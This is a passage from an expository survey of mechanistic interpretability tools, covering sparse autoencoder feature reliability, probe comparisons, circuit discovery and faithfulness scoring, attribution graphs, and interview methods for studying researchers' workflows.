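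A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad examples. To check, annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's other examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones. They rated only one failed text as unrelated. The check was small, and at least one of the researchers helped annotate, but it makes bad examples an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

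Ten texts per feature give only a rough score. A feature that fires on one similar text in five would score zero about one time in ten. The results also leave out most of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, because the rest fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened their example texts. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, removing the features that stopped firing on shortened texts raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Shortening the texts explains some of the low scores they removed, but others may have been real failures.

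One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "maths" and "algebra", the SAE can use fewer features by activating only "algebra" on an algebra text. The "maths" feature then fails to activate on some maths texts, and its top examples don't reveal this. Larger dictionaries have more room for such specialised features, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Absorption may account for part of the drop, but the study didn't separate the causes.

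### How automatic labels get their scores

A million features are too many to label by hand, so developers use language models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual procedure in 2025. A language model reads texts on which the feature fires at various strengths, and some on which it does not fire, then writes a label describing the feature. It then receives new texts without the activations and uses the label to estimate how strongly the feature fires on each. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the actual activations.

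This explains how a label can score above 0.9 when the feature misses most cases of the concept. The texts that don't activate the feature are mostly random, and few of them mention watermelons. If one text in a thousand mentions them, a sample of 100 has at most about a 10 per cent chance of including such a text. The scoring model is therefore rarely given a text that mentions watermelons but doesn't activate the feature, which is the kind that would reveal the missed cases.

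Label scores can also understate how interpretable a feature is. Tian and colleagues found that most features with poor label scores and high sensitivity seemed perfectly interpretable to a human reader. In early trials, they gave the text-writing model the automatic labels along with the examples. The resulting texts activated the features less often than texts written from the examples alone, apparently because some labels were too general.

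A dictionary's average label score depends on how its features are weighted. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored labels by whether a language model could use them to tell texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, a test on which guessing scores about 0.5. The mean was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Smith and colleagues add that a simple mean gives a rare feature as much weight as one that fires on every tenth token. If a dictionary had 99,000 features that each responded to one pair of words, and 1,000 unreadable features that did nearly all the reconstruction, its mean label score would be excellent, but most of what a researcher saw on an ordinary prompt would make no sense. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it fires.

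Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The SAEs still produced features with plausible automatic labels, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a model has learned the concept.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a related check on image models, using untrained SAEs as the control. They created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and tested whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they compared, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. They also found that larger dictionaries could respond less reliably to these changes, and recommend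 moderate sizes. These image results are consistent with the sensitivity study on text.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the two SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features. If the features were the model's own concepts, both SAEs should have learned the same ones.

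Some features that appeared in only one run had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a label score of 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two features' directions were almost unrelated. A researcher who downloaded only the SAE from the other run would have had no sign that the citation feature was missing.

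In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature came back in about 75 per cent of the runs. This looks far better than the earlier result, but the studies differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 160M (also Llama 3 8B and others) | GPT-2 in the main experiment |
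| Activations | MLP output, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Dictionary | about 33,000 features | about 16,000 features |
| Two features match if | the directions that detect them and the directions they write are both similar | the directions they write are similar |
| Result | 42% shared between two runs | 75% average chance of reappearing |

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which probably explains part of the difference. Both studies found that many features recur almost every time, while others are hard to find again.

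Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable features matter by removing features from the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened its predictions much more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. The labels for unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features.

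The unstable features were more than noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two SAEs can describe the same region with different axes, just as positions on a flat map can be described using north and east or north-east and north-west. A researcher who treats the axes as concepts will then get two different lists of concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features that recurred most often into a new SAE, which after brief further training reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Instability may therefore be partly fixable, but the fix requires training several SAEs instead of one.

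Researchers who download a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually can't retrain it to see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same random seed, so no two of them differ only in the seed.

### Google DeepMind's test on a practical task

These tests don't establish whether SAEs are good enough for practical work. Smith and colleagues tried them on a task with a measurable answer, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The difficulty was generalisation, so they trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data, and others sounded dangerous but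 were harmless.

The team compared an SAE-based probe with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE-based probe does the same with the strengths of one or a few features. The team had expected it to generalise better, because relying on a few clean concepts would give it fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

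A linear probe detected harmful prompts better than probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features when both were tested on new prompts. The linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on around 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

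A linear probe scored lower when it was trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The drop was only 0.002 on prompts like those in the training set, but 0.048 on the new ones. The SAE had left information relevant to harmful intent in the error term ε, and a researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed.

Smith and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. The SAE's dictionary may lack the necessary concepts or represent them badly. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. Because of this experiment and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it, though they still consider SAEs worth keeping as one tool among several.

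*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on a much wider range of datasets. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAE probes did not consistently outperform the simpler methods, even under difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. Smith and colleagues mention one contrary result from Anthropic, in which SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

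The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed the conclusion that many readers drew from the DeepMind test. He argued that even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude the ones that looked irrelevant. His objection is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a measure of how accurate SAE features are. It is less relevant to a researcher who needs a working classifier, since the linear probe was simpler and performed better.

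### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know which concept to look for. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, and its supporters argue that this makes it useful for discovering things nobody expected.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set in their data contained questions, and the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

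Other methods might have found this dataset flaw too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by reading the texts that an ordinary linear probe responded to most strongly. Researchers can clearly use SAEs to generate hypotheses, but there is little evidence that SAEs are better for this than simpler methods.

Marks sees more value in using these tools to correct a known problem when no suitable data exists. He and his colleagues had a classifier of short biographies that relied on gender. They used SAE features to remove the gender information without any examples that separated gender from the intended category. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task, which left him less confident that the SAE method would work on harder ones.

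### Checking labels by hand

Researchers who use a dashboard have to do extra work to test its automatic labels, each of which is, in the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, an untested hypothesis. To test a label, a researcher has to read texts from the whole range of activation strengths, write new texts that express the concept in other words, and add texts that come close to the concept but should not activate the feature. Testing a claim that the model uses the feature also requires an intervention.

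A project that relies on 30 features can check each one, and probably needs to. If the features were like the well-labelled ones that Tian and colleagues tested, about two of the 30 would fire on half or fewer of the relevant texts. But Gemma Scope has SAEs with about 65,000 features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to check them all.

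Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to explore every feature, so their tool, described in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, starts from a list of concepts. For each concept, it retrieves the features whose automatic labels have a similar meaning. When they searched for "fox", the results were consistently about Fox News. A researcher can spot this kind of mistake and discard the feature. But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the search depends on the labels, so a feature that responds to foxes but has the wrong label may never appear.

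## What tests show about tools that trace circuits

A feature label or a logit-lens reading describes a single activation. Tracing a circuit means finding which parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. Tests of circuit-tracing software show that researchers can waste a lot of time searching for these parts, and that the score for the finished circuit can mislead them.

### What a full search costs

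The simplest search patches each layer at each token position, one at a time, and records how much the metric changes. A 12-token prompt in an 80-layer model such as Llama-3.1-70B has 12 × 80 = 960 places to patch, so one pair of prompts takes 960 runs and 100 pairs take 96,000. The NNsight developers measured about a third of a second per batch of 32 on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. At that speed, 96,000 runs would take about 17 minutes, and the 70B model would need longer.

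Patching smaller units takes much longer. Patching each of the 64 attention heads per layer separately raises the count to about 6.1 million runs, or almost 18 hours at the speed of the 8B model. There are even more connections than heads, because a head or MLP can feed every later one, and the ACDC algorithm needs a run of the model for each connection. Seth and colleagues, who built CircuitKIT, found that ACDC took 55 minutes to find and score one circuit in GPT-2 Small, compared with one to two and a half minutes for gradient-based methods.

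### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without carrying the patches out. In the landmark example, the Eiffel run is the source of the activations and the Colosseum run is the target that receives them. For each layer and position,

estimated effect = (source activation − target activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes when each number in the target activation changes slightly. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For each pair, the software runs the model forwards once on each prompt and backwards once from the metric. The backward pass gives the gradients for all 960 places, so 100 pairs take 200 forward and 100 backward passes instead of 96,000 runs.

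Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the target activation and the source activation. Suppose a later component outputs max(0, x − 1). If x is 0 in the target run and 3 in the source run, a real patch raises the output from 0 to 2. But the slope at x = 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, and the researcher drops a part that matters. If the curve instead starts steep and soon levels off, the estimate is too high.

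A common fix is to average the slope at several points between the two activations. In this example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1 and 1. Their average is two thirds, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct effect of 2. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) applies this fix to connections. A variant, EAP-GP, bends the path between the two activations to avoid stretches where the gradient is close to zero, and takes about twice as much computation for the same number of points.

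All these methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, position by position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. A landmark whose name takes three tokens would not line up with the four-token "Colosseum". CircuitKIT discards mismatched pairs by default. When its developers loaded a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, they lost 69 of 334 rows this way.

The two prompts must also have different answers. If a researcher pairs a prompt with its paraphrase, the metric barely changes, so the method has nothing to attribute. CircuitKIT can grade a dataset before the search starts by checking token counts, whether the model usually answers correctly, and whether the metric separates the two prompts in a pair.

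### What a faithfulness score measures

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, the researcher ablates everything outside it, which means replacing each component's output with a value that should carry no information about the task. The usual score is

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

The full score is the metric on the intact model, and the ablated score is the metric with every component ablated. For example, the metric could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If it is 3.0 for the full model, 2.6 for the circuit and 0.2 for the ablated model, the faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86.

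The faithfulness score depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing outputs. Common choices are zeros, an average over many prompts, and the activations from the corrupted prompt. Suppose the 0.86 came from corrupted activations, and that with zeros the same circuit scores 1.0 and the ablated model scores 0. Faithfulness then falls to 1.0 / 3.0, or 0.33. Both calculations are correct. Corrupted activations still carry everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the sentence asks for a city, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Zeros remove that shared information and also give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

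Seth and colleagues measured how large the difference can be. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in six models for two tasks. In one, the model completes a year with a later one. In the other, indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". With corrupted activations, all twelve circuits scored at least 0.91, which, taken alone, would suggest that they were equally good. With zeros, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on IOI.

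The score can turn negative. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit for refusing harmful requests scored 0.85 with corrupted activations and −2.61 with zeros. With zeros, the isolated circuit leaned less towards refusing harmful requests than the full model leans towards refusing harmless ones. Software that limits the score to the range from 0 to 1 would show zero and hide this reversal. Seth and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of discovery algorithms. Each research group's code tends to use its own fixed ablation method, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

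Faithfulness also doesn't account for size, so a "circuit" that contains the whole model scores 1. The six-model comparison kept 70 per cent of the components, which makes high scores much less surprising. A fairer check is to compare each circuit with random selections of the same size. All twelve circuits did better than random ones, but the circuit for Gemma 2 2B on IOI did so by a factor of only 1.2.

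### How published circuits did in 2024

The circuits most often used as examples had mostly been evaluated by the researchers who discovered them. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied the same statistical tests to six of these circuits. Two were synthetic, from transformers whose weights were compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: the IOI and number circuits in GPT-2 Small, and two circuits in very small transformers, one for induction and one for completing Python documentation.

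Shi and colleagues set three strict requirements:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: with the circuit disabled, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

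The synthetic circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test.

A circuit that was always slightly worse than the model would fail the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit scores below the model and ignores by how much. The minimality failures matter more in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the number circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. A researcher trying to explain what each connection does would have done much of that work on connections the behaviour doesn't need.

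The same circuits did well in easier comparisons. Those from GPT-2 Small were more faithful than most random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. The GPT-2 Small circuits clearly capture something about how the model does the task, but they are not the exact, minimal mechanism that the word "circuit" suggests.

The test results also depended on the ablation method. When activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, disabling the entire model did less damage on IOI and the number task than disabling only the circuit, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen when zeros were used instead. Shi and colleagues did not check how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

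Published circuits are therefore an unreliable standard for judging new algorithms. An algorithm that correctly left out the removable half of the number circuit would get a lower score for doing so. Developers can rank discovery methods on common tasks using two benchmarks, InterpBench (2024), which uses partly synthetic transformers, and MIB (2025). But as Seth and colleagues point out, both are tied to their own datasets, so researchers studying a new behaviour can't use them to check their results.

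### Six algorithms in one package

CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, is meant to let researchers run such checks on their own data. Its discovery algorithms all save their results in one file format, which records the model, the task, the settings and a score for every component. Six kinds of evaluation and seven applications, including pruning and steering, read that format. A researcher can therefore find a circuit with one method, test it with two kinds of ablation and compare it with another method's circuit without writing conversion code.

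The package still depends on version 2 of TransformerLens, so its users are exposed to the copying errors that TransformerBridge was meant to prevent, at least until the developers add their planned support for version 3. The licence permits research but not commercial use.

Seth and colleagues ran the six best-tested algorithms on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had mapped the circuit for this task by hand, and the comparison used 15 of its attention heads as a reference.

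| Algorithm | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Known heads among its top 15 components | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (one gradient) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

IBCircuit trains a mask that turns components down while preserving the model's performance. CD-T splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. Neither method needs corrupted prompts. ACDC's low scores are partly due to the comparison, which required every algorithm to return the same number of components. Normally, the number of connections ACDC keeps is not fixed in advance.

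CD-T's circuit is faithful by both measures but shares no heads with the published one, because 12 of its 15 highest-ranked components are MLPs. Either the published account omits parts that matter, or circuits of this size achieve faithfulness too easily for it to identify a mechanism. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A high score for one algorithm's circuit therefore doesn't rule out a very different circuit that scores just as high.

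The refinements to attribution patching did not help when activations were replaced with zeros either. The plain version scored best of the three and the most elaborate one worst. For single neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the order was reversed, with EAP-IG scoring 0.24 and plain EAP −0.35. Each result comes from a single random seed, so neither is enough to decide which version to use.

Seth and colleagues repeated one method, EAP-IG, with three random samples of prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92 across the six models and two tasks. Two random selections that each keep 70 per cent of a model's components would have an overlap of about 0.54, because they would share 49 per cent of the components and together cover 91 per cent. The measured overlap is well above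 chance, but it only compares circuits found by the same algorithm on different samples of the same task. Changing the algorithm made a much larger difference.

A faithful circuit may also be a poor guide to changing the model. Seth and colleagues used circuit scores to decide which 30 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. It kept 99 per cent of its accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking, 57 per cent with EAP-IG's and 52 per cent with a random choice. Across ten selection methods, the selections with higher faithfulness under corrupted activations tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This correlation comes from one model and one task, and the developers warn against treating it as typical. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, training only the circuit's parameters worked no better on average than training a random selection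 of the same size.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits discussed so far consist mostly of whole attention heads and MLPs, and parts this large have many unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds circuits out of features instead. The method produces attribution graphs without using corrupted prompts.

MLPs are the main obstacle to following one feature's effect on another, because each MLP mixes its inputs in a non-linear way. Anthropic's answer is the transcoder, which reads what goes into an MLP and uses features to predict what comes out. Unlike an SAE, it can therefore take the MLP's place. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

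predicted output of MLP l = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

The vector a₁ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and the matrix W₁→ₗ converts them into a contribution to layer l. One cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers, which shortens the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues call a model with all its MLPs replaced in this way the replacement model. They built one for an 18-layer language model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, and tested it on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on half of these prompts. On the other half, its graph would have explained a different answer from the one the original model gave.

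The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one as a constant, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original output, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

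With those values held constant, the effect of one feature on another is the strength of the first feature multiplied by a fixed weight. The software can then calculate every connection and draw the graph. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

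The constants appear in the graph as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, even with 30 million features. The problem is much worse on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, and almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but not what had activated them.

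### How much work a graph leaves

An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The software removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output, and the researcher chooses how far it goes. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another acronym prompt:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
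| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. At the default setting, the researcher reads 55 nodes instead of 236, but completeness is 0.17 lower. This graph is small, and pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

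The researcher then has to label the features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They still found numerous mistakes in their own labels in graphs for additions such as 36 + 59, which they could check by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check labels this completely in most subjects.

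After labelling the features, the researchers merge related ones by hand into groups they call supernodes. For example, three features in the first acronym graph respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The researchers also tried automatic clustering, but no version produced all the groupings they needed. They describe grouping by hand as labour-intensive and likely to lose information.

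Researchers need supernodes, which are groups of related features, because a single feature is often narrower than the concept they have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs of the same behaviour may therefore contain different features, and a researcher has to judge whether they show the same mechanism.

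A finished graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, and the researcher has to test it through steering. To test the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one supernode at a time. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted. More generally, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another agreed fairly well with the measured effects (rank correlation 0.72). Predictions were reasonable one layer after the change but much worse many layers later.

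In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is coarse. It supports the main steps of a proposed explanation of the model but leaves most of the graph's individual connections untested.

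### What the graphs leave out

The researchers hold the attention patterns constant, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why an attention head attended to a given position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". The model uses an induction circuit to complete it with "Sally". The graph shows only that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the model matched the two "Aunt" tokens, a step that older methods had already explained.

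The gap matters more where nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Asked to choose from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced that answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many such cases, and consider the graphs "essentially useless" in them.

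Graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which switch off when a question is about a well-known person. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive, but the graph omits them. In such cases the researchers had to go back to constructing pairs of prompts. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

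Access has improved since Anthropic released its code for use with open-weight models. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the graphs, displays them in a browser for users to annotate, and lets users test hypotheses by setting features to chosen values. It works only on models that already have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report on Neuronpedia that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have also replicated and extended the method.

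### Tracing attention on single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal directly with the missing attention. Their method, ACC++, needs neither transcoders nor corrupted prompts. It starts from the score that decides how strongly a head at position d attends to position s:

score = x_d · Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into separate channels, each of which responds to one direction at position d and one at position s. Because each residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, the software can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. It removes these contributions, largest first, until the head no longer attends to position s. The software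 treats the removed contributions as the explanation for the head's attention, then applies the same procedure to the heads that supplied them.

On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, ACC++ graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for its predecessor. Franco and colleagues checked that the smaller graphs still account for where the heads attend. This is a narrower test than faithfulness, which concerns the model's answer. Separately, they found that ablating the contributions on IOI often had a measurable effect on the answer too. ACC++ fills a gap in attribution graphs but doesn't reproduce their detail, because it treats each MLP as a single node.

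Because the method takes little enough compute to run on every prompt, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits within a task. IOI prompts fell into groups with different circuits. In GPT-2 the circuit depended on the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes of wording. When the researchers ran the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific information between them.

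This casts doubt on using one circuit to describe a whole task. If GPT-2 Small uses different connections for different name orders, a single IOI circuit has to include them all, and some will be idle on any given prompt. This may partly explain why Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of the published circuit, though neither group tested that. A researcher who builds a dataset from one sentence template may therefore describe a mechanism that the model uses only for that template.

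ACC++ also labels its connections automatically, using a procedure like the one developers use for SAE features. Franco and colleagues counted a label as acceptable if a language model matched it to the connection's strongest examples more reliably than to random text. Even by this lenient standard, only 31 per cent of the connections in Gemma 2 2B had acceptable labels, compared with 63 per cent in the smaller GPT-2 Small. In an average Gemma graph of 215 connections, a researcher would have acceptable labels for about 67 and would have to interpret the rest by hand.

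## What researchers report in surveys, interviews and their own accounts

Tests can show that a feature label is wrong or that a search takes an hour, but not which problem researchers lose the most time to. Finding that out requires asking researchers about their work or watching them do it. A formative study is research with prospective users, done before a tool exists, to find out what the tool should do. Very few formative studies have been published on mechanistic interpretability. The most detailed interviews are with people who build commercial machine-learning models, whose work only partly resembles reverse-engineering.

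### How an interview study works

The choice of participants limits what a study can find. Developers planning a circuit-tracing tool would want to talk to people who have recently traced a circuit and people who tried and gave up, since those who gave up may have met obstacles the others didn't. They would also want researchers from both companies and universities, because the two groups have different hardware.

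The field is small, so researchers usually recruit study participants by starting with acquaintances and asking them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Hong, Hullman and Bertini recruited 22 machine-learning practitioners this way for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The method is quick, but people who know one another often share tools and habits.

Most such interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can reorder them and follow up on the answers. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), the interviewers first asked participants about their background, then about why they wanted explanations, which methods they used and what difficulties they had. Two researchers attended every session. The participants in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) were interview researchers, and their interviews began with questions about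 their approach to research and a recent project.

Researchers often analyse the transcripts with thematic analysis, which means coding passages and grouping the codes into recurring themes. Here is an invented example of how that leads to a tool:

1. **Transcript.** One researcher saved the activations of layer 20 overnight, then needed layer 15 and had to start again. Another saves every layer just in case and keeps filling the disk.
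2. **Codes.** The analyst marks the first passage "rerun for a missing layer" and the second "saves too much".
3. **Theme.** Both people have to decide which activations to keep before they know which ones matter.
4. **Requirement.** The tool should let users add a layer later without repeating the rest of the analysis, or at least show how much storage a run will need.

Neither researcher asked for these features. The last step is the developers' own judgement, so they need to show participants a prototype before relying on that judgement.

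To keep one person's reading from deciding the result, two of the three researchers in Hong and colleagues' study coded some of the interviews separately, compared their codes and agreed on a common structure before coding the rest. The third then made an independent pass. They acknowledge that their main categories also reflected what they had set out to learn.

Small samples are good for discovering problems and bad for counting them. If a problem affects a share p of researchers, and everyone affected mentions it, the chance that it comes up at least once in n randomly chosen interviews is

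1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A problem that affects one researcher in ten has a 90 per cent chance of coming up at least once in 22 interviews, and a 47 per cent chance in six. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024) reported only themes that came up in at least three transcripts. With 22 interviews, that rule would keep the one-in-ten problem just 38 per cent of the time. The rule guards against building a tool around one person's complaint, but it could also hide a difficulty that only the few people working on very large models have.

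Not everyone affected by a problem will mention it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based on 17 interviews, warns that if some respondents expressed a view, the others did not necessarily disagree. Their interviews may not have reached that topic.

### Asking about past work and asking about wishes

A researcher who is asked what tool they want will probably describe a better version of one they already use. Asking what they did last time can uncover work they no longer think of as a problem. For example, an interviewer might ask about the last patching experiment with a puzzling result. The researcher may recall that the model still answered "Rome" after the patch, and that they spent an afternoon checking the prompt, the token positions and the library version before rerunning everything in plain PyTorch. They might never have asked for a tool to do those checks, because they consider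 them part of the job. The interviewer can then ask how long each check took and whether any of them found the cause.

Asking researchers only about past work leaves out the experiments they never attempted. Someone who chose GPT-2 Small because a 70B model wouldn't fit on the available GPUs may describe a project with no memory problems. The interviewer also has to ask what the researcher considered and dropped.

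Neither approach will reveal errors that the researcher never noticed, such as the silent bugs that followed the change in Hugging Face's library, so interviews can't replace software tests.

### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

In March 2022, a team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a call for responses, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability is one part of it. The team planned to build assistants based on language models and wanted to know which would be useful. It received 22 responses, some of them incomplete.

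The team asked respondents how they spent their time and which imagined tools would help them. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but one said coding and debugging took up 70 to 75 per cent of their interpretability time. Another answer, possibly from the same person, was that turning new ideas into code is slow and that interpretability work involves a lot of it.

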